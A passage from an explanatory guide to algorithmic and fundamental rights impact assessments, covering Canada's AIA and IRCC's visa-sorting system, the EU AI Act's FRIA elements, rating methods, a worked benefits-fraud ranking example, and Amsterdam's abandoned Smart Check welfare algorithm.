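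Consultation now counts for more of the mitigation score. On the old form it was worth two of 46 points, which a department earned by talking to anyone inside government and anyone outside it. In October 2025 it was worth ten of 75. The form now has separate questions on whether the department consulted the clients most affected and the communities likely to be harmed, and a department that did not must explain why. Departments must also describe the concerns people raised and what they did about them.

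Departments now rate the effects that a decision could have on rights, health or income, rather than those it "will likely" have, which makes it harder to dismiss a rare but serious outcome. The new form also has an "unsure" option for whether the training data represent the clients and whether the data contain harmful biases, so at least those two gaps in knowledge become visible.

The revision slightly reduced the impact questions' share of the possible risk points, from a third to 31%, because the sections on the system and the algorithm grew faster. It did not change the 80% threshold or the instruction about unknown answers.

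### Canada's visitor visas

The immigration department, IRCC, uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the system identifies routine cases, such as applications from some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and sorts the rest by complexity. The system approves eligibility for routine cases. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. In the January 2022 notice that extended the system to all such applications, IRCC (2022) stressed that the system never refuses applications or recommends refusing them.

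IRCC published the AIA three days before that notice. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, confirms that the system was rated Level II. The department chose "little to no impact" for rights and freedoms, reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings, and follows the immigration rules. The outside review dates from 2018, a year before the directive took effect, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) notes that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

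Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compare these documents with what applicants write to each other online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Canadian immigration forums on Reddit, dated from June 2021 to September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the posts in the three topics that were only about visitor visas: refusals, waiting, and when and how to apply.

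On paper the system is easy to understand, because it uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. Outside reviewers praised its transparency but also suggested trying more complex models, which IRCC declined because they would be harder to explain. Applicants see none of this and try to work out the criteria from one another's results. One post describes a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover on the way to Japan and reported having C$1,500 for his stay in Canada. His refusal letter gave insufficient finances as a reason. The writer asked, "Is this not enough?", which gave the study its title. Others ask whether an American visa will speed up the process, or how much money an Afghan family living in Kuwait should show.

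Many posts are about processing time. Users watched the official estimate climb from about 210 days to more than 390, and tried to predict their own wait from other people's dates. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once wanted them with her for the birth in November. She didn't know whether to apply again immediately or wait until the next year, because another refusal might count against them.

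No risk question in the questionnaire counts a long wait as a harm to the person waiting. Departments rate how long the effects of a decision could last, but the wait comes before the decision. Delay can count as a reason for the system, because it appears as a possible consequence of not automating. The new form also lets departments tick a box for having service standards on timeliness, which counts as a safeguard. The researchers add that sorting gives people with simple cases faster approvals, while people with complicated cases, who often have more at stake, may gain little.

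The visitor visa topics made up about 5% of the study's posts, or about 160, and the researchers do not present them as representative of applicants. People who got a visa in three weeks have little reason to post, and the data left out deleted posts. More importantly, applicants cannot see whether the software affected their case. Officers wrote the refusals, and delays and vague letters may have been just as common before the system existed. To find out whether sorting made complicated cases slower, researchers would need IRCC's processing times for similar applications before and after sorting began.

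The study also describes an assessment with 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, in which only nine risk questions invite a long answer. Those totals match the 2025 form, but the Open Government Portal lists the record as last changed in January 2025. The count of nine may therefore not describe the form IRCC filled in, so it is safer not to rely on it.

In response to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, IRCC said that officers assess every application fairly whatever the country of origin, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, pointed out that applicants have no formal way to challenge the sorting, and that the records they can obtain don't clearly show whether it played a part. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, argued that an officer who sees a high-risk flag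 starts looking for reasons to refuse, though she said she had found risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. According to the AIA, however, officers receive no information about the system's analysis. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because no independent review has examined whether the sorting produces different outcomes for different nationalities.

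### An impact is what the form measures

The visa case helps to explain an argument by Metcalf and colleagues about impacts, the measurable substitutes that assessors use for harms. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the people who design an assessment choose which impacts to measure, and usually choose ones that an organisation can describe and manage. An organisation can therefore meet every requirement of the assessment and still miss the harms people suffer.

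IRCC's answers fit this description well. A foreign visitor generally has no legal right to enter Canada, so "little to no impact" on rights may be legally correct. A refusal is reversible in that the person can apply again. But the department assessed whether the decision could change, not what applicants lost in the meantime. A later approval would come too late for the woman who wanted her parents at the birth, and a wedding guest whose visa arrives in August has still missed the wedding in June.

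A defender of the form can fairly reply that an AIA covers one piece of software, and that a sorting tool shouldn't be blamed for every fault of the visa system. That answers the complaint about generic refusal letters, unless someone shows that sorting affects them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about waiting, because the tool exists to decide which applications go faster. The 2025 form partly addresses this problem. A department that applies a tool to only some of its clients must now say whether being left out could harm the others. IRCC could use that question to discuss people whose applications miss the fast route, if it counts them as left out. But it could also reply that the tool sorts everyone and so leaves no one out.

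No number of questions will cover every harm, so an assessor should collect the harms before opening the form. In the benefits example, the debt counsellor, the helpline staff and the claimants' panel would each list what they expect to go wrong, in their own words. The assessor would then look for a question that covers each item. High-interest loans belong under economic interests, and a parent's anxiety under health and well-being. The form has no obvious place for families who stop claiming because they fear an investigation, since the office never makes a decision about a claim they did not file. A harm like that should go into a separate annex, with its own rating and a named person accountable for it, even if it adds nothing to the score.

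## Judging effects on people's rights

A rights-based assessment can account for families who stop claiming social assistance because they fear an investigation. They are entitled to this assistance, and the city's plan keeps them from getting it.

The assessor starts with a list of people's rights and examines how the system affects each one. In the EU the usual list is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which runs from human dignity to protection against a second trial for the same offence. For each right, the assessor looks for an interference, meaning anything that limits what a person can do or have under that right. Interferences are often lawful, as when a tax inspector reads someone's bank statements, which interferes with her privacy but usually with good reason. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and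 be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. An interference that fails this test is a violation. Only a court can decide whether it fails, so the assessor judges how serious the interference is and whether the reasons for it are likely to justify it.

Each safeguard counts only towards the right it protects. The audit trails and access controls that earn points in Canada's assessment improve data protection in a rights assessment, but they do not help a claimant whom the model selects because she has moved house often.

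### The six elements of a FRIA

Article 27(1) of the EU AI Act lists six elements that every FRIA must contain. In the benefits example, the answers might look like this:

| Element | A good answer | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model ranks all claims. The top 1,000 a year go to an investigator, and payment stops until the investigator closes the file | The system supports efficient claims handling |
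| How long and how often | From March 2028, on about 10,000 claims a year, with a review after twelve months | Continuous use |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | All claimants, above all the 1,000 under investigation, their children, seasonal workers and a minority group that files 3,000 claims | Citizens |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | Each year about 700 people with correct claims lose their payment for up to two months. Minority claimants run more than twice the risk of others | Minimal risk, since the supplier guarantees a model free of bias |
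| Human oversight, in line with the provider's instructions | Investigators see why a claim ranks high and can restart payment without asking a manager. A colleague rechecks fifty files a month | A human is always in the loop |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including internal responsibility and complaints | The head of benefits restores payment within two days of a justified complaint, and suspends the model if the gap between groups passes a set limit | Complaints follow the usual procedure |

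The good answers give an outsider something to check. A journalist can ask for the fifty files, and a council member can ask what the set limit is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, an online course from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warns against answers like those in the last column: conclusions without evidence, generic measures such as training, and reliance on the provider's assurances. It also treats a FRIA as weak if it covers only privacy.

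The six points leave out the important questions of whether the city needs the model and whether another method would do less damage. The sixth covers what the deployer will do once harm has occurred, but by then a family may already have missed the rent. The DPIA does require a judgement of necessity and proportionality, but only for the use of personal data. ECNL lists a discussion of less intrusive options, including "no AI", among the signs of a strong FRIA, and a city would do well to add this as a seventh element.

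### The rights that practitioners miss

The fourth element is the hardest, because people can't describe a risk to a right they haven't thought of. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), shows how often people overlook rights in this way. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the agency held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and independent experts about systems in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews about schools, recruitment and policing.

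| Sector | What the systems do | A right that no interviewee named |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Recognise dialects, search for information on countries of origin, find security-related remarks in hearings | Liberty, for instance if the output contributes to detention |
| Education | Assess young children's reading | Education |
| Employment | Rank applicants, assess their skills, recommend jobs | Freedom to choose an occupation and the right to work |
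| Law enforcement | Estimate whether a complaint to the police is false, predict prisoners' behaviour | The presumption of innocence and the right of defence |
| Public benefits | Classify applicants' health, transcribe and summarise talks with caseworkers | Social security and social assistance |

In public benefits, five of the eight providers and deployers raised discrimination without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection. One mentioned that people might lose income, which relates to the right to social assistance, but did not name that right. In asylum, a provider of dialect recognition saw no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that the evidence might influence the decision. The only law enforcement provider knew of no particular risk to any right. A deployer of the prisoner tool relied on two audits that had found no bias, but an outside expert said the tool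 seemed to rate Roma prisoners as more dangerous.

None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Their risk assessments dealt mainly with data protection, technical faults and legal or business risks. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar study by the agency in 2020, but it did not always lead to action. One employer measured its system's bias by gender and age but then introduced no new measures.

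The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the FRIA duty applied or a template existed. People may also forget rights in an interview that they would notice on a printed list. But a list wouldn't have been enough for one person working in public benefits, who agreed, when the interviewer named specific rights, that the system might affect those rights but said they didn't know enough to judge. The finding is good evidence that teams need both a list and someone who can explain it, but weak evidence of how many organisations in Europe have the problem.

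Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 Charter rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others as well. Checking them all need not take long, because assessors can use the description of the system to exclude rights that clearly don't apply. One expert told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that his or her organisation does this, starting with questions about 50 rights. A city can ask its national human rights institution about the rights that remain. The European network of these institutions, ENNHRI (2025), says its members are particularly well placed to advise on fundamental rights impact assessments.

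### Three methods in use, and HUDERIA

A deployer can use one method to organise the work, another to run the discussion and a third to rate the results.

ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the centre produced with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is the most useful for organising. It is mainly for public authorities and has five phases. In the benefits example they would go roughly like this:

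1. Planning and scoping. The city chooses the team, sets aside time and money, and decides that the assessment will cover the stopped payments as well as the ranking.
2. Assessing and mitigating. The team writes scenarios, such as a fruit picker whose income jumps every July, and rates how severe and how likely each harm is. It then looks for a measure against each one.
3. Deciding and reporting. Someone with authority weighs the remaining risk, and the city publishes a summary.
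4. Monitoring and review. The city checks whether the measures work and reopens the FRIA when circumstances change.
5. Consultation. This runs through the other four, so claimants can comment on the scope in the first month and on the error rates a year later.

Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute adds in ECNL's course that the team needs a mandate to advise against using the system. Without one, phase 2 can only produce a list of improvements.

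The Dutch FRAIA is better at getting people to talk, as its fifteen trials showed. The 2021 edition takes a group through seven questions: which right the algorithm affects, whether a specific law applies, how serious the interference is, what the aim is, whether the algorithm serves it, whether there is a milder way, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the interference that remains. A group that answers these in order has carried out most of the legal test in Article 52. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) announced a revised edition in February 2026. Utrecht University simplified the tool, moved explanations into a separate guidance document and marked the questions that relate to Article 27. A Dutch city can therefore use the discussion to prepare its FRIA, though the ministry still warns against treating the tool as a checklist.

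Mantelero's rating method is the most precise. The assessor takes one right at a time and judges the likelihood and severity of harm to it. Likelihood combines the probability that the harm occurs with exposure, the share of the affected people it would reach. Severity combines gravity, which is how bad the harm is for those people, with the effort it would take to reverse it. The results are labels, from low to very high. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity into a rating for that right. Mantelero does not allow ratings for different rights to be added into a total.

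He also keeps the benefits of the system out of the rating. The assessor first asks whether the organisation needs AI for the task, then rates the harm, then asks whether competing interests justify it, and finally returns to the question of alternatives. This order makes it harder to rate a severe harm as moderate just because the system saves money.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024, and using it is voluntary. Users first analyse the context to find out which systems need closer attention, then involve affected people, assess risks and impacts, and plan mitigation. They assess the scale of a harm, how many people it reaches, whether those people can recover from it and how probable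 it is, which is close to Mantelero's four factors. The main practical difference is scope. HUDERIA would prompt the city to ask whether the council can still control benefits policy when a supplier's model decides whom to investigate, which could easily be left out of a list of individual rights. The ECNL guide or the marked FRAIA questions are a more direct way to produce the six answers that the AI Act requires.

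### The benefits example, right by right

A model that wrongly flags 28% of one community's correct claims and 3% of everyone else's needs little weighing, so this example uses less extreme figures. Of the 10,000 claims, 500 contain a serious error. The model flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 contain a serious error, so investigators look into 700 people whose claims are correct.

A minority group files 3,000 of the claims. Its error rate is 5%, the same as everyone else's, so 2,850 of its claims are correct. The group receives 350 of the 700 wrong flags, which affect 12.3% of its correct claims. The other claimants file 7,000 claims, of which 6,650 are correct, and the other 350 wrong flags affect 5.3% of those. Both groups receive the same number of wrong flags, but as a share of correct claims, the minority group's rate is more than twice as high.

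The comparison with a random check of the same size shows who gains from the model:

| Per year | Random check of 1,000 | The model's top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors found, out of 500 | 50 | 300 |
| People with correct claims under investigation | 950 | 700 |
| Of these, minority claimants | 285 (10% of their correct claims) | 350 (12.3%) |
| Of these, other claimants | 665 (10%) | 350 (5.3%) |

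Again the total improves, but minority claimants are worse off. Each year 315 fewer majority claimants face an investigation without cause, but 65 more minority claimants do.

Using Mantelero's factors, one defensible set of ratings is:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Medium. The harm is certain to occur, but it reaches about 7% of people with correct claims | High. The city can pay back two months' benefit but can't undo an eviction |
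| Equal treatment | High. The extra risk falls on everyone in the group | High. Back payment leaves the same extra risk in place next year |
| An effective remedy | High, if the letter doesn't say why payment stopped | Medium. A clear letter and a quick complaints desk would repair most of it |
| Data protection | Very high. The model reads every file | Medium. The files include school records, which the city could remove |

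Removing the school records would improve the last row and leave the first three unchanged. The average of the four would fall, so the city could report progress even though the same 700 people would still lose their payments. This is a good practical reason not to combine different rights into a single score.

The entry in the likelihood column depends on which event the assessor counts and over what period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that a harm can look rare per interaction and common over a year. A minority claimant with a correct claim has a 12.3% chance of an investigation this year. If she files a correct claim every year for ten years, and each year's ranking is independent, her chance of at least one investigation is 73%, against 42% for other claimants. In reality the rankings won't be independent, because the model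 uses much the same data about her each year. Some people will probably be investigated repeatedly while others never are, so the average understates the harm to those people. The city should record the event and the period beside every probability.

The legal test comes next. The plan has a legitimate aim, which is to find serious errors in the use of public money. The city must also have the power to stop a payment before it has found anything wrong. If it doesn't, the plan fails at once. The model clearly serves the aim, since it finds six times as many serious errors as the random check.

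Necessity means that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well. The random check is not such a measure, because to find 300 serious errors the city would have to open about 6,000 files, 5,700 of them on people with correct claims. The city can therefore reasonably argue that ranking claims is necessary, but not that stopping the payments is, because an investigator can read a file just as well while the family still receives its money. The city might reply that it rarely recovers money once a claimant has spent it. That would justify stopping a payment when the investigator has found evidence of a serious error, but not when the model has only ranked the claim highly.

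The gap between the groups needs its own justification. Under EU equality law, an apparently neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The two groups make serious errors equally often, so the claimants' conduct doesn't explain why one group is wrongly flagged at more than twice the rate of the other. Suppose the supplier retrains the model without past addresses. The new version finds 280 serious errors and wrongly flags 720 people, 216 of them from the minority group. The rate of wrong flags is now 7.6% in both groups.

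Treating the two groups equally means that the city misses 20 more serious errors. It also investigates 154 more people from the majority without cause, and 134 fewer from the minority. The old version therefore investigates 20 fewer blameless people overall, but it does so by making one ethnic group carry a risk that its behaviour does not warrant. Finding 20 more errors out of 500 is a weak justification for that. The old version would probably fail the proportionality test. The new version, with payments continuing during the investigation, has a fair chance of passing.

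### Whether anyone can rate a right

Some lawyers think the labels in that table make no sense. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman objected that the draft AI Act applied the methods of risk regulation to threats to human rights, which those methods don't suit. Scientists can measure the physical harm that environmental and health law deals with, but threats to human rights are much harder to quantify.

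Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, trace the dispute to two ways of thinking. In the lawyer's tradition, an authority either respects a right or violates it, and it can violate a right without causing any damage. If the city chose claimants by ethnic origin but closed every file within an hour, so that nobody lost money, it would still be discriminating. A risk manager who multiplied probability by financial loss would get zero. Malgieri and Santos accept this criticism of risk scores and add that such scores favour economic and medical harm, for which numbers are easy to find, over harm to privacy or free expression.

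They still defend rating, because they think the assessor should rate the interference and leave a court to decide whether it is a violation. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with her private life. Filming her there is worse, filming her through her living room window is worse again, and filming her in the toilet is close to the worst case. Most people would agree on this order, even though they couldn't say exactly where the violation begins. Courts make such comparisons too. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice wrote of "measuring the seriousness of the interference". Judges have to tell serious interferences from slight ones to apply the proportionality test. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing very large online platforms and search engines, follows the same approach. It rates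 the severity, duration and reversibility of an interference and looks separately at effects such as lost money.

This convincingly answers the claim that rights have no degrees, but it supports only a scale that ranks cases. The filming example puts cases in order without showing how much worse one is than the next, which is why Gasiola and colleagues recommend ranking. Money could in theory provide a common unit, and an EU court once awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but nobody has a price for free expression or the rule of law. Adding is meaningless on a scale that only ranks, since no one can know whether two medium interferences equal one high one. This is a second argument for Mantelero's refusal to produce a total, and a serious problem for any form that turns rights into points.

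Malgieri and Santos criticise Mantelero's scale too. They complain that many methods explain severity with words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are only synonyms for it. They also find his reliance on expert judgement unavoidable but poorly guided. Assessors can address this by tying each label to facts before they rate anything. For social assistance, the city could define "high" as a loss that leaves a family unable to pay for rent or food within a month, and "medium" as one that the family can cover from savings. The debt counsellor and the data scientist would then be using the same definitions when they disagree. Malgieri and Santos also want the assessor to consider how affected people and society perceive the interference, which an expert panel can't learn from its own members.

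Another option is to do without a scale. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose reasoning as lawyers do, through increasingly specific scenarios and arguments that new facts can overturn. The city might conclude that it is allowed to stop payments because it rarely recovers overpayments. If the finance department then reports that it recovers most of them in instalments, that conclusion no longer holds. This method shows the reasoning better than a coloured grid and suits the final weighing of reasons. It is less useful to a city that has to decide which of its thirty systems to examine first.

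There is also disagreement about whether to rate probability or severity first. If the assessor multiplies the two, a catastrophic but very unlikely harm can score lower than a frequent nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies that severity comes first and probability matters only afterwards. For example, the Act's ban on certain police uses of live face recognition does not depend on how often mistakes occur. On this reading, the risk of a child going into care because the family lost its home belongs in the city's FRIA even if it might happen once in ten years.

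They also include the system's benefits and the cost of regulating it in the overall judgement of risk. That may describe how a legislature sorts systems into classes, but it is a poor model for a deployer. Mantelero's order is safer because it keeps the deployer from weighing its own savings against other people's rights before anyone has seen how serious the interference is.

Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, worry more about who applies the scale than about the scale itself. The Act lets providers decide whether the remaining risk of their own systems is acceptable, although the people who bear that risk may judge it very differently. Smuha and Yeung also fear that the FRIA will become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it for deployers. Gasiola and colleagues describe how organisations that choose their own method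 can engage in "risk hacking", picking whichever interpretation of risk gives the lowest result. For example, an organisation might collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

If the city follows 60 wrongly investigated families and none loses its home, the observed eviction rate is zero. But if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would show no evictions about one time in twenty, so the city can't confidently rule out a rate nearly that high. Among 700 people a year, 5% would be 35 evictions. Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under several interpretations, so the FRIA should report both the observed zero and the possible 35. The city should also fix its definitions before it sees the results, and let the claimants' panel rate severity separately from the project team. If the team rates it "medium" and the panel rates it "very high", the FRIA should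 include both ratings and the reasons for each.

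## Turning findings into a decision: change, approve or stop

A rating does nothing for a claimant unless somebody has to act on it. For each serious finding, the assessment should record who will do what, by when, and who answers for the risk that remains. In the benefits example, the model retrained without past addresses still wrongly flags 720 people a year. The entry for their stopped payments could look like this:

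| Part of the entry | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | About 720 people a year with correct claims lose their payment for up to two months |
| Measure | Keep paying until an investigator has written down evidence of a serious error |
| Owner | Head of benefits |
| Date | 1 February 2028, a month before launch |
| Test | Each month the city's auditor reads every file with a stopped payment. One without written evidence means the measure has failed |
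| Residual risk | The 720 still go through an investigation, and the city can't recover every overpayment |
| Who accepts or refuses it | The alderman for social affairs, in writing, by 15 February 2028 |

The test of a measure has to be whether it reduces the harm. The head of benefits could truthfully report that the new payment rule is in force while the city's software still stops every payment as soon as an investigator opens a file. A measure that arrives after the launch protects nobody on the first day, so until it works, the assessor should rate the risk as if it did not exist.

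The person who accepts the residual risk should not be the owner of the measure. The head of benefits wants the model to start on time, but the alderman has to defend it before the city council. The alderman can approve the plan, send it back for changes or stop it. A limited trial is also possible, if it has an end date and the city writes down beforehand which results would stop it.

A measure that reduces one harm can cause another. A family that is in fact being overpaid €300 a month will owe another €600 if the city keeps paying for two months while it investigates. This added debt needs its own entry in the assessment, perhaps with a limit on monthly repayments.

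### The safeguards Canada attaches to each level

Canada's federal government leaves less of this to negotiation because it sets minimum safeguards for each impact level. The table follows the amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). These were still a proposal in November 2024, so departments should check each entry against the directive now in force.

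| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two outside experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | As Level I | Also points to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account of the system on a website | Also individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
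| Human role | The system may decide alone, but staff can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The requirements changed most at Level I, the lowest level. In the 2023 directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required no notice at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II. It also let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert. The proposal removed that option, which was sensible because a journal's referees may never look at what happens to clients.

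The duty to give individual reasons applies only when a decision denies someone a benefit or service, or involves regulatory action. In the benefits example, a department that stops a payment during an investigation could argue that it hasn't denied anything yet, and the claimant would wait two months without an explanation.

In its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to look for outside reviewers with at least five years' relevant experience, or equivalent education, and to cover both technology and ethics. Reviewers declare conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. The Secretariat advises caution when two departments review each other's work. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review and scheduling it when the system is nearly finished but the department can still change it.

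The reviewer first checks the questionnaire against the evidence. If any answers are wrong, the review pauses until the department has dealt with them, because the answers determine the system's impact level and therefore its safeguards. A system like the benefits ranking stays at Level II only with 62 mitigation points, so losing one unjustified point would raise its level and require a human decision. The reviewer then examines the data, model, fairness, privacy, security and complaint routes. The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones such as the choice of metric. The department responds with corrective actions or reasons for rejecting the advice, and the assistant deputy minister considers the report and the response before launch.

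The review is a useful check, but the department chooses the reviewer and can launch despite a major issue. Instead of the full review, it may publish a plain-language summary that it writes in consultation with the reviewer. The Secretariat only encourages departments to publish their response, so readers may learn that the reviewer found a problem but not whether anyone fixed it. Before signing the contract, reviewers would be wise to ask for the right to approve the summary.

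### When a person makes the final decision

It is easy to promise that a human will decide, and doing so can have legal advantages. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, explains that human review has two roles in UK data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and so subject to stricter rules, and it is also a compliance task in itself. An organisation may therefore add a human reviewer to avoid the stricter rules, whether or not that person can change the outcome.

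Human review can work well. The call workers in Allegheny County could reduce the algorithm's racial disparity because they knew the whole case and were free to depart from its score. An official who sees only the score has no other information to check it against. Officials will also soon learn to follow the algorithm's list if they have four minutes per file, or if they must write a justification for clearing a claim but not for opening an investigation.

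The person also has to come before the harm, which the investigator in the city's original plan did not.

The city can check whether its officials are exercising judgement. Since 72% of the claims the retrained model flags are correct, an official who clears only 2% of them is probably following the model. A low clearance rate isn't conclusive, because some claims look suspicious until somebody investigates. For a better test, the city can give officials 100 closed files before the launch, all labelled as flagged, although the model flagged only 50 and the rest were drawn at random. If officials want to investigate the random files as often as the others, they are relying on the label instead of the contents of the files.

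### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used nearly all of these safeguards on an algorithm for checking welfare applications, but still ended the project after trying it on real applicants. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) presents an investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

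The city began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which applications to send for investigation, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand bank records, summon people to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and payments could be late during an investigation. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find more errors. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

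Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a DPIA, a FRAIA and a separate AI impact assessment. One official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff had training and work instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

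The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefits recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check. Officials first showed it the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the 3% figure understates what the city hoped to find. The council's main objection, that the city should not profile everyone who asks for help, did not depend on that figure.

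The city went ahead and tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

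How large the bias was depended on how the city measured it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
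| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off, because a flag against one of them was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread unnecessary investigations evenly. That is a defensible aim, but the third measure better describes the position of an honest applicant. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants ran 1.7 times the risk that Dutch applicants did, compared with 1.3 times on the city's measure. No statistical test can show which measure is right, so someone accountable to voters should make the choice.

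The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it retrained the model. It gave less weight to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to such cases among people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applicants with nothing to investigate. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

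Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned in a letter that correcting the model for one characteristic could leave it unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found that retraining had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

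### What the pilot revealed

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check. The city had wanted fewer investigations, and an official was supposed to check each flag before one began, but the number rose. The share of applications that deserved investigation barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

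Lighthouse Reports says the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

Some of the gap between men and women may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (a tenth of them) and 98 women. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of the men, the chance would fall to about one in thirty. The result alone was therefore weak evidence of discrimination against women. But the burden was on the city to show that the model was fairer and better than its caseworkers, and it showed neither in the pilot.

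The project team wanted to keep testing for about another year. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's executive, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The earlier work was still worth doing because it removed questionable variables, caught the bias against migrants before it harmed anyone, and measured the old process. It also left records good enough for outsiders to check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, city officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals without releasing any applicant's file. But the assessments could not show how the retrained model would treat the next 1,600 applicants.

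The city could probably have learned that at less risk. It could have scored new applications for three months without showing anyone the scores, while caseworkers worked as before. Investigators could then have checked samples of the applications flagged by the model and by caseworkers, plus some that neither had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. This would also have preserved the comparison with caseworkers. The journalists' article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but the Lighthouse methodology reports that the model fully replaced the old selection, which left the city nothing to compare it with.

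After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased, and it has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". An organisation that rejects a new system should also assign someone to fix the faults it found in the old one, and set a deadline.

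### Whether refusal has to be possible

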